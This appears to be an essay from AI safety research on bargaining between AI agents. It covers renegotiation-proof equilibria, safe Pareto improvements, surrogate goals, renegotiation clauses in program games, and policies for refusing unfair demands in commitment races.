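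Cooper and Kühn attribute the continued cooperation to verbal punishment, which the theory leaves out. Of the subjects whose partner had cheated them, 73% used the second conversation to tell the cheater off, with remarks such as "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". This let victims punish cheaters without giving up any money. When subjects instead had to choose from a short list of messages, the chance to renegotiate had no effect on cooperation. Cooper and Kühn think that limiting messages may also explain why Andersson and Wengström, who did so in a similar way, found less cooperation.

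The evidence that rebukes deterred cheating is indirect. The 20 subjects who were rebuked cheated on about half of their agreements, as often after a rebuke as before. The other 56 cheated on only 2% of theirs. Cooper and Kühn make what they call an educated guess that these subjects behaved well because they wanted to avoid a rebuke, but they may have had other reasons. An agent that cares only about consequences would not care about a rebuke that does not lower its payoff, so the finding that punishment became weaker is more relevant to such an agent than the finding that cooperation survived.

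### Endless war and unequal terms

The same theory applies to bargaining if agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B divide 100 new units every day. Each states a demand, and neither gets anything if the demands total more than 100. They plan for A to demand 60 and B to demand 40. They also plan that if B ever demands more than 40, both will demand all 100 from then on.

This war is a subgame-perfect equilibrium because, while both sides demand all 100 units, neither can gain anything by changing its own demand. But both would rather return to a 60–40 split, so the plan fails the weak test. To this extent, the theory supports the reply that capable agents would not fight forever over a refused demand.

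If B refuses its 40 units, they could instead punish B by giving A 80 units and B 20 the next day, before returning to 60–40. Only B would want to skip this punishment. Because they always divide all 100 units when they follow the plan, no change could benefit both, so the plan passes the strong test as well as the weak one. A plan that gives A 90 units every day would also pass, as would one that gives B 60. Renegotiation-proofness rules out waste in this game, but it does not make the terms more equal.

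Renegotiation-proofness limits inequality in some games. In Farrell and Maskin's model of price-setting firms, the firms can share a monopoly's profits in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium only if each gets at least about 32%. A firm with a smaller share would have so little to lose that its rival could not punish it effectively and still make enough profit. If the firms set quantities instead of prices, each needs more than a ninth of the profits for the equilibrium to be weakly renegotiation-proof, and more than a quarter for it to be strongly renegotiation-proof. The daily division of 100 units has no such limit, because A can leave B with nothing while taking all 100 units itself.

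The weak test does not exclude every endless war either. If A and B each demand everything from the first day, regardless of what happens, their plan contains no better future to compare with the war, so it passes the weak test. It fails only the strong test, because both would prefer some plan that divides the units.

A more serious problem arises if A and B start with different plans. Suppose A follows the plan that gives it 60 units, while B follows the mirror image, which gives B 60. On the first day, both demand 60 and get nothing. Each agent's plan treats the other as the offender, so on the second day both demand 80 and get nothing again. Each then sees the other as refusing a deserved punishment. If neither changes its plan, they will never get anything, even though both plans pass the strong test.

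These two agents resemble the AGIs that go to war over different definitions of bullying. To end the conflict, A and B would have to agree on who had been in the wrong, or at least on a division that doesn't depend on the answer. Farrell and Maskin assume that they could, because the players in their theory are "competent negotiators" who easily agree on a believable plan such that no other believable plan is better for both. That is a reasonable assumption for studying which threats survive renegotiation. But if the reply relies on it to show that capable agents would avoid incompatible demands, the reply assumes that the agents have already solved the bargaining problem.

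### Renegotiation as another round of bargaining

The theories of Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray, and Pearce do not describe how players reach a new agreement. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2023) argue that standard models of long-term relationships have no real role for bargaining power. Features that seem to represent it, such as one side's right to make a final offer, do not change which payoffs are possible.

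Miller and Watson had already proposed an alternative in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (2013). In their model, players bargain repeatedly over how to continue, and their plan also covers what they will do if they fail to agree. The theory requires that this behaviour not depend on how the talks broke down, so the players could not, for instance, reserve a special punishment for whoever rejected the last offer. Miller and Watson find that the best play under agreement generally requires that, when the players disagree, they do worse than they could. Even patient players do not always reach an efficient outcome. Whether they do depends on both the game and the rules of bargaining. An earlier draft also shows that the players' relative bargaining power strongly affects how well they can do together.

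What agents would do during a disagreement affects the terms they agree on. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and if their talks fail, they fight for one day and then talk again. If neither gets anything from the fight and both bargain equally well, we can expect them to agree on 50 units each. Now suppose A can salvage 20 units from a day of fighting and B nothing. An agreement then creates 80 extra units, and if they split these evenly, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The prospect of a fight improves A's terms even though no fight takes place. Each agent therefore has a reason to make disagreement less harmful to itself and more harmful to the other.

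If we treat renegotiation as bargaining, it also faces the same obstacles as the original negotiation, including hidden information, competing ideas of fairness and the temptation to commit first.

An existing plan can also discourage renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin assume that an old plan has no force once both players have agreed to replace it, but they describe two theories that drop this assumption. In Peter DeMarzo's theory, any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Many threats then become believable again, because a new agreement lasts only as long as neither player prefers the old one.

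Geir Asheim's theory gives a reason why a player might reject a truce. Suppose A has cheated and B offers to skip a punishment that would hurt them both. B could use the truce to cheat A, then insist on returning to the original rules. Those rules do not punish B, because both players were already departing from them by skipping A's punishment. Since B cannot reliably promise to keep the truce, A could end up worse off than if it had accepted its punishment. A therefore rejects the truce, even though both would gain from one they could rely on.

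Larger groups raise further problems because some members might make a new agreement without the others. Farrell and Maskin extend their results to more than two players but doubt that either of their tests is appropriate in that case.

### When the agents can no longer revise their plans

All these theories assume that players can revise their plans at every point. Even where a player may refuse a new agreement, nothing physically prevents the players from making one. An irreversible commitment removes this freedom. Suppose A and B have each locked their successors into demanding 60 of the 100 units every day. They get nothing on any day. Both would prefer almost any other arrangement, but no remaining agent can change the demands.

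The results on renegotiation even suggest a reason for creating such commitments. Suppose A demands 60 units a day and B considers refusing. B expects that after one day without agreement, both would accept an even split. By refusing, B loses 40 units today and gains 10 on every later day, which is worthwhile if δ is above 0.8. A can threaten endless war, but B knows they would both abandon it. With δ = 0.9, B refuses and each gets an average of 45 units a day.

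Now suppose A can make the threat irreversible and B learns of this in time. B then does better by accepting 40 units a day, so A gets 60 instead of 45. B would gain just as much by making an irreversible threat first, so the two are back in a commitment race. If agents can be relied on to renegotiate, their ordinary threats are less effective, so each has a stronger motive to make a threat it cannot renegotiate.

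Commitments that expire would limit the damage. If both demands lapsed after ten days and the agents then agreed on an even split, they would lose about 65% of the total value with δ = 0.9, and about 10% with δ = 0.99. Very patient agents could recover from a long clash if both were still able to bargain and there was still something to divide. A war that destroyed one side or the resources would end the repeated game and the chance to renegotiate. If the demands never expire, A and B can escape a clash only by having included a way to renegotiate in their original commitments.

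## Building renegotiation into the commitment itself

Two agents with incompatible locked-in demands can still avoid a clash if their commitments already contain instructions for replacing the clash with a better outcome. The instructions only have to specify an outcome that both agents prefer to the clash, and don't have to settle what division would be fair. But an agent will include them only if they don't weaken its position, and they work only if the other agent has included compatible ones.

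### Improving on a bargain without predicting it

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who each send a representative to bargain for them. Each player trusts its representative's abilities but has no probabilities for how the representatives will play. The players may still be able to find a safe Pareto improvement, which here means a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

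Suppose two countries would by default go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have in a war. Both would then avoid the destruction. They would have to agree on what those chances are, but not on who deserves the territory.

An older example is the surrogate goal. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's power station unless A hands over some units. A could design its successor to care about a worthless painted stone slightly more than about the power station. B would then do better to threaten the stone, and if the successor refused to hand over the units, B would smash only the stone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a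 year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which also calls the new goal a "honeypot".

The successor has to yield to threats against the stone about as readily as it would have yielded to equally credible threats against the power station. If it yields less readily, B goes back to threatening the power station, and if it yields much more readily, A loses bargaining power. The right level may be hard to find because the two sides rarely both know how attractive each threat is to the threatener, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In the model in Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), only the threatener knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through the reactions of third parties.

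These improvements are safe only relative to a particular set of original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes what Oesterheld calls a gap in the theoretical justification for the method: showing that an improvement beats the original strategies does not show that a player will choose it over every other option. Suppose A and B expect their representatives to clash and get nothing, and a safe Pareto improvement would give each of them 45 units. Both prefer it to the clash, but B might do better still by ordering its representative to lock in 60 before A's representative has done anything.

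Oesterheld discusses one possible response, which is to adopt the surrogate goal before considering any other commitment. Another response is to look for a change that improves on every strategy an agent might start with, including locking in 60.

### A program with a renegotiation clause

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* takes the latter approach. In its program games, each player chooses the program that seems best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player.

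A renegotiation program consists of a default program and a clause. For every outcome that the defaults might produce, the clause names an outcome that is at least as good for both players. If the default outcome is already efficient, there is nothing to improve. Suppose A's default is to lock in 60, and its clause replaces a clash with an even split. A's program then runs as follows:

1. It checks whether B's program also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it plays its default against B, which means locking in 60.
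2. If B's program has a clause, A's program works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies both clauses to that result.
4. If the clauses name the same outcome, it plays its part in that outcome.
5. If they name different outcomes, it plays its part in the default outcome.

If B submits the same program, both programs calculate that their defaults would clash, find that both clauses specify an even split, and carry out that split, so the clash itself never has to happen.

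The table shows what each agent gets if both have a default demand of 60.

| | B has no clause | B has the same clause |
|---|---|---|
| A has no clause | 0 each | 0 each |
| A has a clause | 0 each | 50 each |

If B stays flexible, A gets 60 with or without the clause. A therefore never loses by including the clause, as long as B's demand does not depend on whether A includes it.

A program with a renegotiation clause concedes no more to a rigid B than it would without the clause, so B gains nothing by leaving out its own clause. By contrast, a policy of demanding 60 but accepting 40 from a rigid counterpart gives B a reason to be rigid.

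### Whether anyone would punish the clause

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever program a player would otherwise have chosen, it expects to do at least as well by making that program the default of a renegotiation program. They also assume that a player includes a renegotiation clause when doing so doesn't change its expected payoff. Together, the result and the assumption provide the less rigid option that premise 3 requires, and each agent is willing to choose it on its own account.

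The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. This means that if A's and B's programs don't end up renegotiating, B's program must treat A's program exactly as it would have treated A's default alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that it would be odd for B to respond differently to two programs that behave the same way towards B.

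But some programs would break this rule just because of how they recognise each other. In the Scheduling Game, person 2's conditional program gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". Adding a renegotiation clause changes that text, so person 1 gets nothing from that program. Person 1 also expects to face a rigid program 40% of the time. Even if that program has a matching clause and agrees to slot 3, person 1 now expects only 0.4, compared with 1.8 from the plain demand.

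The designer of the conditional program could avoid this by making it respond to the other program's default and ignore the clause, but it is less clear whether the designer would want to. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents may base their demands on crude signs, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because they fear that using more detailed information would let others exploit them. An agent without a clause might then bargain harder against agents that have one.

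Suppose some versions of B give way to a plain demand for 60 but insist on 60 themselves when they see a clause. By including the clause, A loses 60 units against such a B and gains 50 against a rigid B with a matching clause. Including it is therefore worthwhile for A only if A is at least 1.2 times as likely to meet the rigid B as the B that punishes the clause. A could skip this calculation if it were certain that nobody would punish the clause, but agents that know little about each other would have to make it.

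### Agreeing on an improvement

The clauses also have to match, or both agents get nothing, as they would have without any clauses. Agents therefore have to settle on one improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. Unless they can solve it, they may only repeat their original disagreement when they renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both agents. If the sets don't overlap, the programs play their defaults.

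Both programs need to use the same rule for picking, but the agents have no reason to fight over which one, because they could reach the same outcomes under any of the rules by changing their sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to choosing a common programming language.

To see which outcomes A can safely accept, suppose the agents can agree on any shares between 40 and 60, and can also leave some units unused. Whatever else A accepts, it also accepts every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A 40 to 60. B likewise adds every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B 40 to 60. The only outcome in both added sets is the one where each agent gets 40 and they waste 20 units. If they agree on nothing better, they get this outcome instead of nothing.

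A can offer this without encouraging B to bargain harder over the improvement, because 40 is what B would get by conceding as much as possible to A. If A also offered an even split, B would have a reason to remove 60–40 from its own set, so that the even split was the best outcome left in the overlap. A could then get 10 units less against a B that would otherwise have accepted 60–40.

The outcomes A adds to its set must also depend on which program it faces. Suppose that against one version of B, A would otherwise get 55 units and B 30, with 15 unused. If A's set always included 40 each, the rule might pick that outcome, and A would lose 15 units. A's program therefore adds only outcomes that give A at least as much as it would otherwise get. Against this version of B, it adds the outcomes that give B 40 and A at least 55.

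DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is willing to extend its set in this way, and that if all players do, each gets at least its worst payoff among the game's efficient outcomes. They call this worst payoff the Pareto meet minimum, but "floor" is a simpler name. The proof compares how A does with and without the added outcomes. If B's program accepts none of them, nothing changes for A, and if it accepts some, the new outcome is at least as good for A as the old one.

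This argument also requires A to be certain that B's program won't punish A's additions by withdrawing outcomes it accepted before, and that its only possible response is to accept some of the added outcomes. The rule for picking an outcome must also never leave either agent worse off when the new options are ones that both like at least as much as the old result.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since identified a flaw in the published design. The program offers the floor to any counterpart that uses a program of the same general type, even one that has become more aggressive about which improvements it will accept, so the counterpart has little to lose by being aggressive. The Center thinks the designer could fix this by making the offer conditional on the counterpart's behaviour, but it has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

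### What the floor is worth

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting at slot 1, meeting at slot 2, and lotteries between them. Each person's floor is 1, their worst payoff among these outcomes. Person 1 adds slot 1, slot 3 and the lotteries between them, all of which give person 2 exactly 1. Person 2 adds slot 2, slot 3 and the lotteries between them. Only slot 3 is in both sets of additions, so the assistants choose it, and the two people meet and get 1 each instead of 0. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each person 2 on average, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree to one.

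The value of the floor varies widely between games, because it depends on the most lopsided efficient division and on how bad a clash would be.

| Divisions that are possible | Each gets in a clash | Floor | Each saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares from 40 to 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Any split of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any split of 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |

If every split of 100 units is possible, giving everything to B is efficient, so A's floor is zero. B's floor is zero for the same reason, even though each agent demanded only 60. The guarantee therefore adds nothing if a clash just leaves each agent with none of the 100 units. But if a clash also destroys things the agents already had and leaves each at −100, the floor is 100 units better for each agent than the clash.

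The method is therefore most useful against the most destructive conflicts. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands that its values make up half of the successor's. B demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their clauses could replace this outcome with a struggle for control without doomsday devices. The agents would still be in conflict and might be no closer to agreeing on the successor's values, but both would prefer this to being destroyed.

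DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the theorem's assumptions cannot guarantee more than the floor, because agents that renegotiate for many rounds may still end up barely above it. In the version with shares between 40 and 60, suppose there are ten rounds and each agent believes that the other will probably end up accepting 41 units, which would leave 59 for itself. Each therefore plans to concede only 0.1 units per round. After ten rounds, each has 41 units and they have wasted 18. The proof covers any game where two players cannot both get their best possible payoff. Agents with more accurate beliefs about each other could do better, but that accuracy would have to come from something other than the renegotiation program.

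### When conflict becomes cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement makes agents at least as well off for any given demands. But agents that expect it may choose larger demands, much as insured people may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this moral hazard.

Suppose both agents know that, under a renegotiation clause, a clash between two demands of 60 will leave them with 40 each. If A locks in 60, it gets 60 when B stays flexible and 40 when B also locks in 60. If A stays flexible, it gets 50 or 40 in those same cases. Locking in can no longer hurt A, and the same is true for B, so neither has a reason to hold back. If both lock in, each gets 40, compared with the 48 each expected in the mixed equilibrium without the clause. The clause would have helped both agents if their demands had stayed the same, but it changes their demands and leaves both worse off.

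The effect is similar when the clause prevents a greater disaster. If a clash leaves each agent at −100, each locks in a demand for 60 about 7% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, they clash 0.4% of the time, and each expects 49.3 units. If a clause raises each agent's payoff from a clash to zero, they are back in the original game, where they clash 4% of the time and each expects 48. Clashes become nine times as common, and the agents are slightly worse off on average, though the worst outcome is much less bad. People outside the conflict might still welcome the change if a clash without the clause would have harmed them badly.

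The calculation changes if the agents misjudge each other and would have clashed even without a renegotiation clause. Suppose a clash leaves each at −100 and each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will lock in 60. Locking in is then worth 52 units and staying flexible 49.5, so both lock in. A clause then saves each of them 100 units without changing their demands. Renegotiation helps agents most when their demands come from mistaken beliefs, and least when they anticipate everything, including the renegotiation.

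An agent might therefore refuse to renegotiate unless the other side limits its demands. The Center considers two conditions the agent might impose. The first, participation independence, requires the other side to demand the same amount as it would have if the agent had refused to renegotiate.

This matters most if one agent sees the other's program before choosing its own. Suppose A publishes a demand for 60 with a clause that replaces a clash with an even split. B gets 40 if it gives way, but 50 if it demands 60 and includes the same clause, so it demands 60. Without the clause, B would have given way and A would have got 60 instead of 50.

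If both agents include the clause, each gets 50. But suppose A leaves it out of any demand it makes before seeing B's. A then gets 60 if B sees A's demand before committing. If A sees B's demand first, it can include the clause and get 50. If both commit before seeing the other's program, A gets nothing. When the agents are equally likely to be first, A gains by leaving out the clause as long as the chance of both committing blindly is below about 9%. Faster verification lowers that chance, so it can discourage agents from including the clause.

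Participation independence would solve this problem. A could write its clause so that it applies only if B would have demanded 60 even if A's program had no such clause. If B has read A's program, it does not meet this condition, because it would have given way to a plain demand. B therefore gives way, and A gets 60. If both agents commit without seeing each other's programs, neither demand is a response to the other's clause, so the clause applies and they split the prize evenly instead of clashing.

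The other condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part in renegotiation. Suppose a clash leaves each agent at −100, matching renegotiation clauses would raise this to zero, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will lock in 60. If A expects no renegotiation, it stays flexible, because locking in has an expected value of 44 units, compared with 49 for staying flexible. If A thinks a rigid B is more than 50% likely to have a matching clause, it locks in. Its program may then demand 60 from every counterpart, with or without a clause, which satisfies participation independence. But A chose that program only because it expected renegotiation. If B locks in 60 without a clause, both end up at −100 in a conflict that A would otherwise have avoided.

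The Center considers it an open question whether agents would insist on foreknowledge independence. This requirement would be harder to satisfy because it concerns why an agent, or the people who built it, chose a demand, and they could have made that choice long ago. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because they know the AI will use surrogate goals.

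### Checking what an agent would have done

To rely on participation independence, A has to know how B would have treated a program that A did not submit. In a program game, A's program can learn this from B's code. Outside such models, A may be able to confirm what B's commitment does in the actual situation, but not what it would have done in another. A then cannot tell whether B has raised its demand because of the clause.

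The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier. If A gives its AI a surrogate goal and hands over all the bargaining to it, others could check the change to the AI's goals instead of having to predict its response to every possible commitment. This has yet to be worked out, and it would require others to read an AI's goals reliably.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards. In one design, the players commit in advance to a rule that translates each result of a "token game", whose moves have no effect of their own, into a result of the real game. For example, A and B might promise to divide the 100 units according to whether each announces "60" or "flexible", except that two announcements of "60" would give each of them 20 units instead of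 starting a fight. Afterwards, anyone can compare the division with the announcements.

Such promises require less than a program game does, since no agent has to read another's code. But if the agents can discover a breach only afterwards, something else has to deter it, such as a penalty or the loss of future dealings. Checking afterwards can also show that the agents kept their promises, but not whether the promises changed their demands. For example, the final division does not reveal whether A would have announced "60" if two such announcements had led to a real clash.

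### How agents could lose the chance to renegotiate

Renegotiation requires compatible clauses on both sides, so either side can prevent it alone. If A locks its successor into demanding 60 from everyone and ignoring all clauses, nothing B puts in its own program will make renegotiation possible. Larger groups are even more fragile, because in the many-player version of the theory, one program without a clause sends all the others back to their defaults. If ten agents each had an independent 90% chance of including a clause, all ten would include one only 35% of the time.

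An agent could also lose the option by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it under control. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult a human, but only if they had thought of this exception before the rule took effect.

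Agents can also be technically able to renegotiate but lose their reasons to do so. The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, it cares about the stone when it sets its demands, so it has something to lose by demanding too much. If A sets its demands first, while expecting B to threaten only the stone, it can demand more without risking anything it cares about. B can foresee this and may refuse to direct its threats at the stone.

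The order in which different agents commit raises a similar question. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their programs independently. If one agent commits first, its decision to include a clause might reveal private information, such as an especially strong fear of conflict. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without the independence assumption, but it has not finished checking this.

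If agents have less reason to renegotiate once one of them has moved, an agent that waits could lose its chance of a safe Pareto improvement. The advice to delay binding commitments would then conflict with the advice to adopt a renegotiation clause early. The Center acknowledges in its own plans that discouraging AI systems from committing hastily might also delay the commitments that would make renegotiation possible.

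## Refusing to reward early commitment, and what agents must share for that to work

Renegotiation limits the damage from incompatible demands, but agents might also prevent such demands by making sure nobody profits from them. The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through a simple version of this idea in 1984. He imagined people who cannot deceive one another and never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, and asked how they would gain by changing their dispositions.

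### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who says "I will do this unless you comply" gives a warning if doing it would hurt only the other person, and makes a threat if it would hurt them both. A bank gives a warning when it says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. In the 100-unit example, A's refusal to take less than 60 is a threat, because A gets nothing if B refuses too.

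Among Parfit's people, anyone can gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. The others can see that he means what he says, so they give in, and he can claim the largest share of any joint gain. The others can defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in to threats, even when refusing will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller avoids threats that he expects to backfire, so he leaves alone anyone he can see is a threat-ignorer.

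In Parfit's example, two such people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to use it. The victim ends his slavery by turning himself into a threat-ignorer. The bomber then briefly forgets this and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bomber kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to acquire the disposition, since it offered a great and nearly certain benefit at a small risk. He also thinks it was irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut.

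The victim's disposition protected him only while the bomber kept it in mind. In a commitment race, A may lock in its demand before it can learn B's disposition, and B is then in as much danger as if A had known and forgotten.

Parfit also remarks that the bomber was foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any such change in his victim. If he had, the victim could not have freed himself safely. Parfit suggests that a threat-ignorer could be a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. Both sides can therefore use the same tactic, and each has a reason to use it first.

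### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

A threat-ignorer in B's place would turn down 40 units every time, but B could deter A by refusing less often. Yudkowsky describes a less strict policy for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

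Suppose B thinks an even split is fair, and A locks in a demand for d units, where d is more than 50. If B accepts with a probability just under 50/d, A expects just under 50 units, less than it would have got by asking for 50. For a demand of 60, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The table ignores the small margin.

| A demands | B accepts | A expects | B expects | They clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
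| 50 | 100% | 50 units | 50 units | 0% |
| 60 | 83% | 50 units | 33 units | 17% |
| 90 | 56% | 50 units | 6 units | 44% |

B could also deter A by refusing every demand above 50, but B would get nothing whenever A made such a demand anyway. Or B could accept with a probability equal to the share A leaves it, such as 40% for a demand of 60. This also makes 50 the best demand for A, but it causes many more clashes, and B would reject even a demand for 50 half the time. Under Yudkowsky's policy, B accepts as often as it can without making unfair demands profitable.

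Mikhail Samin, who has defended the policy at length, stresses that B should respond to A's demand in the same way no matter how or when A made it. If B accepts a demand for 60 with the same probability whether A committed this morning or a century ago, A gains nothing by committing early. If everyone expected this, no one would race to commit first.

B doesn't need to refuse as often if a clash would hurt A more. Suppose each agent loses 100 units in a clash instead of ending up with nothing. B can then accept a demand for 60 about 94% of the time, because a 6% risk of losing 100 units brings A's expected gain down to 50. But if A demands 90, B has to refuse about 21% of the time and expects to lose about 13 units, whereas it would gain 10 by always accepting.

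B therefore needs to know how much A would lose in a clash. If B believes A would lose 100 units when A would actually get nothing, B refuses too rarely, and A gets 56 units on average from demanding 60. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright, and an agent that knows a little to accept only as often as it can be sure is safe. Under this advice, agents that know less about each other clash more often after an unfair demand.

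A also has to know B's policy, and it can't learn much about that policy from a single encounter. If A demands 60 and B accepts, A can't tell whether B always accepts such demands or refuses them one time in six. B could announce that it refuses one time in six and then accept every time, so A has reason to doubt the announcement unless it can inspect how B makes its decisions.

### When some agents always yield

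A may not know which kind of agent it will meet. Suppose a share y of agents always give in, and the rest accept just often enough to leave A with 50 − e units on average, where e is the margin by which they make an unfair demand unprofitable. An agent that asks for 50 gets it from everyone. By demanding 60, A expects 60y + (50 − e)(1 − y), so the demand pays whenever

10y > e(1 − y).

For a demand of 90, the left side becomes 40y. The next table shows what share of agents must yield for each demand to be worthwhile.

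| Margin e | The others accept 60 | They expect, if A demands 60 | Demanding 60 pays if more than this share yield | Demanding 90 pays if more than this share yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 33 units | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 30 units | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 67% | 27 units | 50% | 20% |
| 50 (always refuse) | 0% | 0 units | 83% | 56% |

The tiny margin in Yudkowsky's policy is enough to make unfair demands unprofitable if all agents follow the policy, but a few agents that always yield can make large demands profitable again. The others can compensate by refusing more often, but they then lose more whenever someone does make an unfair demand.

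An individual agent may also prefer to give in and let others refuse. Suppose A demands 60 from everyone because it cannot tell them apart. With a margin of 5, an agent that follows the policy expects 30 units, while one that always gives in gets 40. If enough agents give in, the demand becomes profitable. The problem disappears if A can read each agent's policy before choosing its demand, because A would then demand 60 only from agents that give in.

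Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well. He does not regard this as an objection to his original argument, because such agents are not consequentialists in his narrow sense. He also thinks the incentive to bully reverses once an agent expects to meet many others with defences against exploitation, because bullying them would waste resources, start fights and perhaps lead the others to gang up on it. Ganging up makes the margin in the inequality larger. If each agent that refused also helped to impose a penalty, so that A lost 40 units on average, e would be 90, and A would benefit from demanding 60 only if more than 90% of agents yielded.

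A's decision, however, depends on the share of yielding agents that it expects. Suppose the margin is 5 and A thinks that half of the agents yield, when in fact none do. A expects 52.5 units from demanding 60, so it makes the demand, and a quarter of its encounters end in a clash.

### Two ideas of a fair share

So far both agents have agreed that an even split is fair. Suppose instead that each sincerely believes its own fair share is 55, perhaps because each gives more weight to its own contribution. A demands 55. B thinks A deserves only 45, so it accepts with a probability just under 45/55, or 82%. A then expects about 45 units and B about 37. They clash about 18% of the time, even though neither wanted more than it thought fair.

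If they make their demands at the same time, each tries to hold the other to an average of 45 units. If both succeed, they average 90 of the 100 units between them. Only clashes lose units, and each clash destroys all 100, so they must clash 10% of the time. This happens, for example, if each gives way 68% of the time and they split the prize evenly when both do.

The loss grows with the disagreement. If each agent thought it deserved 75 units and held the other to 25, they would clash half the time. With the rival Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky claims, which added up to about 117, the two agents would lose about 17 units on average.

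A 17% loss is much better than the all-out war in Kokotajlo's example, where each AGI had bound itself to punish the other heavily. Yudkowsky's policy calls for no punishment beyond refusal, and he says he would not be locked into warfare with someone who demanded $6 of $10 instead of $5. Agents therefore don't need exactly the same idea of fairness to avoid the worst outcomes. But a 17% loss could still be a catastrophe if it means a 17% chance of losing everything.

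One remedy would be for agents to revise their ideas of fairness when others keep refusing their demands. A commenter on Samin's defence of the policy doubted that this is safe. If A moves towards B's standard after each refusal and B never moves, they eventually agree that B deserves 55 and A deserves 45, so B gains by being stubborn. Samin answered that children playing together can learn from refusals, but adults dealing with aliens probably should not revise their standard, and certainly not towards one that treats the two sides unequally. Keeping a fixed standard protects each agent from manipulation but also preserves any disagreement they start with.

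The policy also gives each agent a reason to want its own standard known first. If A already knows that B will hold it to just under 45 for demanding 55, A does slightly better by asking for 45. That avoids a clash but gives B 55.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) and the discussion that followed it raised the question of why an agent should expect the other side to come to accept its standard of fairness. The other side might instead punish standards that are too far from its own. Suppose A refuses even an equal split with any agent whose standard would give A less than 60. If B learns this before it has settled on a standard, B gets 40 by adopting A's and nothing by insisting on 50. A has replaced a threat about units with a threat about standards, as Parfit's bomber could have done by threatening to ignore any change in his victim. B can resolve not to let such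 threats influence its standard, but A can make the same resolution.

### Whether an unfair demand must be foolish

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that would respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He argues that if B responds sensibly to a demand for 60, A cannot escape the consequences by committing earlier. He is right about the consequences A faces, but A chose its demand based on what it expected to happen, and it may have expected B to give in.

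In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (August 2023), DiGiovanni argued that a conflict can be bad for everyone ex post even though each agent's choice was best ex ante. In later comments, he applied this to agents that carry out harmful threats for no benefit. Such an agent need not be obviously stupid, because it may be acting on a commitment that looked profitable when it was made. One example is the A that wrongly thought half of its counterparts would yield.

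DiGiovanni argues that a fair demand, backed by refusals in proportion to how unfair the other side's demand is, solves the problem only under one of two assumptions:

- Virtually all agents that are capable enough to take part in high-stakes bargaining use this policy.
- The other side chooses its own policy as the best response to this one.

He finds neither plausible. The second is a problem for defenders of the policy because B itself is not choosing a best response to A. B refuses to adapt to A's demands because it would lose bargaining power if it did, and A can reason the same way. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk raised a similar objection to Samin's defence. The agent making a threat and the agent receiving it must both decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's, and at first sight their reasons seem the same. Something, such as cooperation among the targets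 of threats, would have to break this symmetry in favour of the fair agent, but other factors may favour the agent making threats.

The dispute then turned to whether an agent can avoid the problem by being updateless, that is, by keeping to the policy that looked best before it learned anything about the other side. Yudkowsky objected to describing such agents as afraid of information. He argued that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. In his view, only an agent that punished others for learning things, to its own detriment, could make knowledge harmful.

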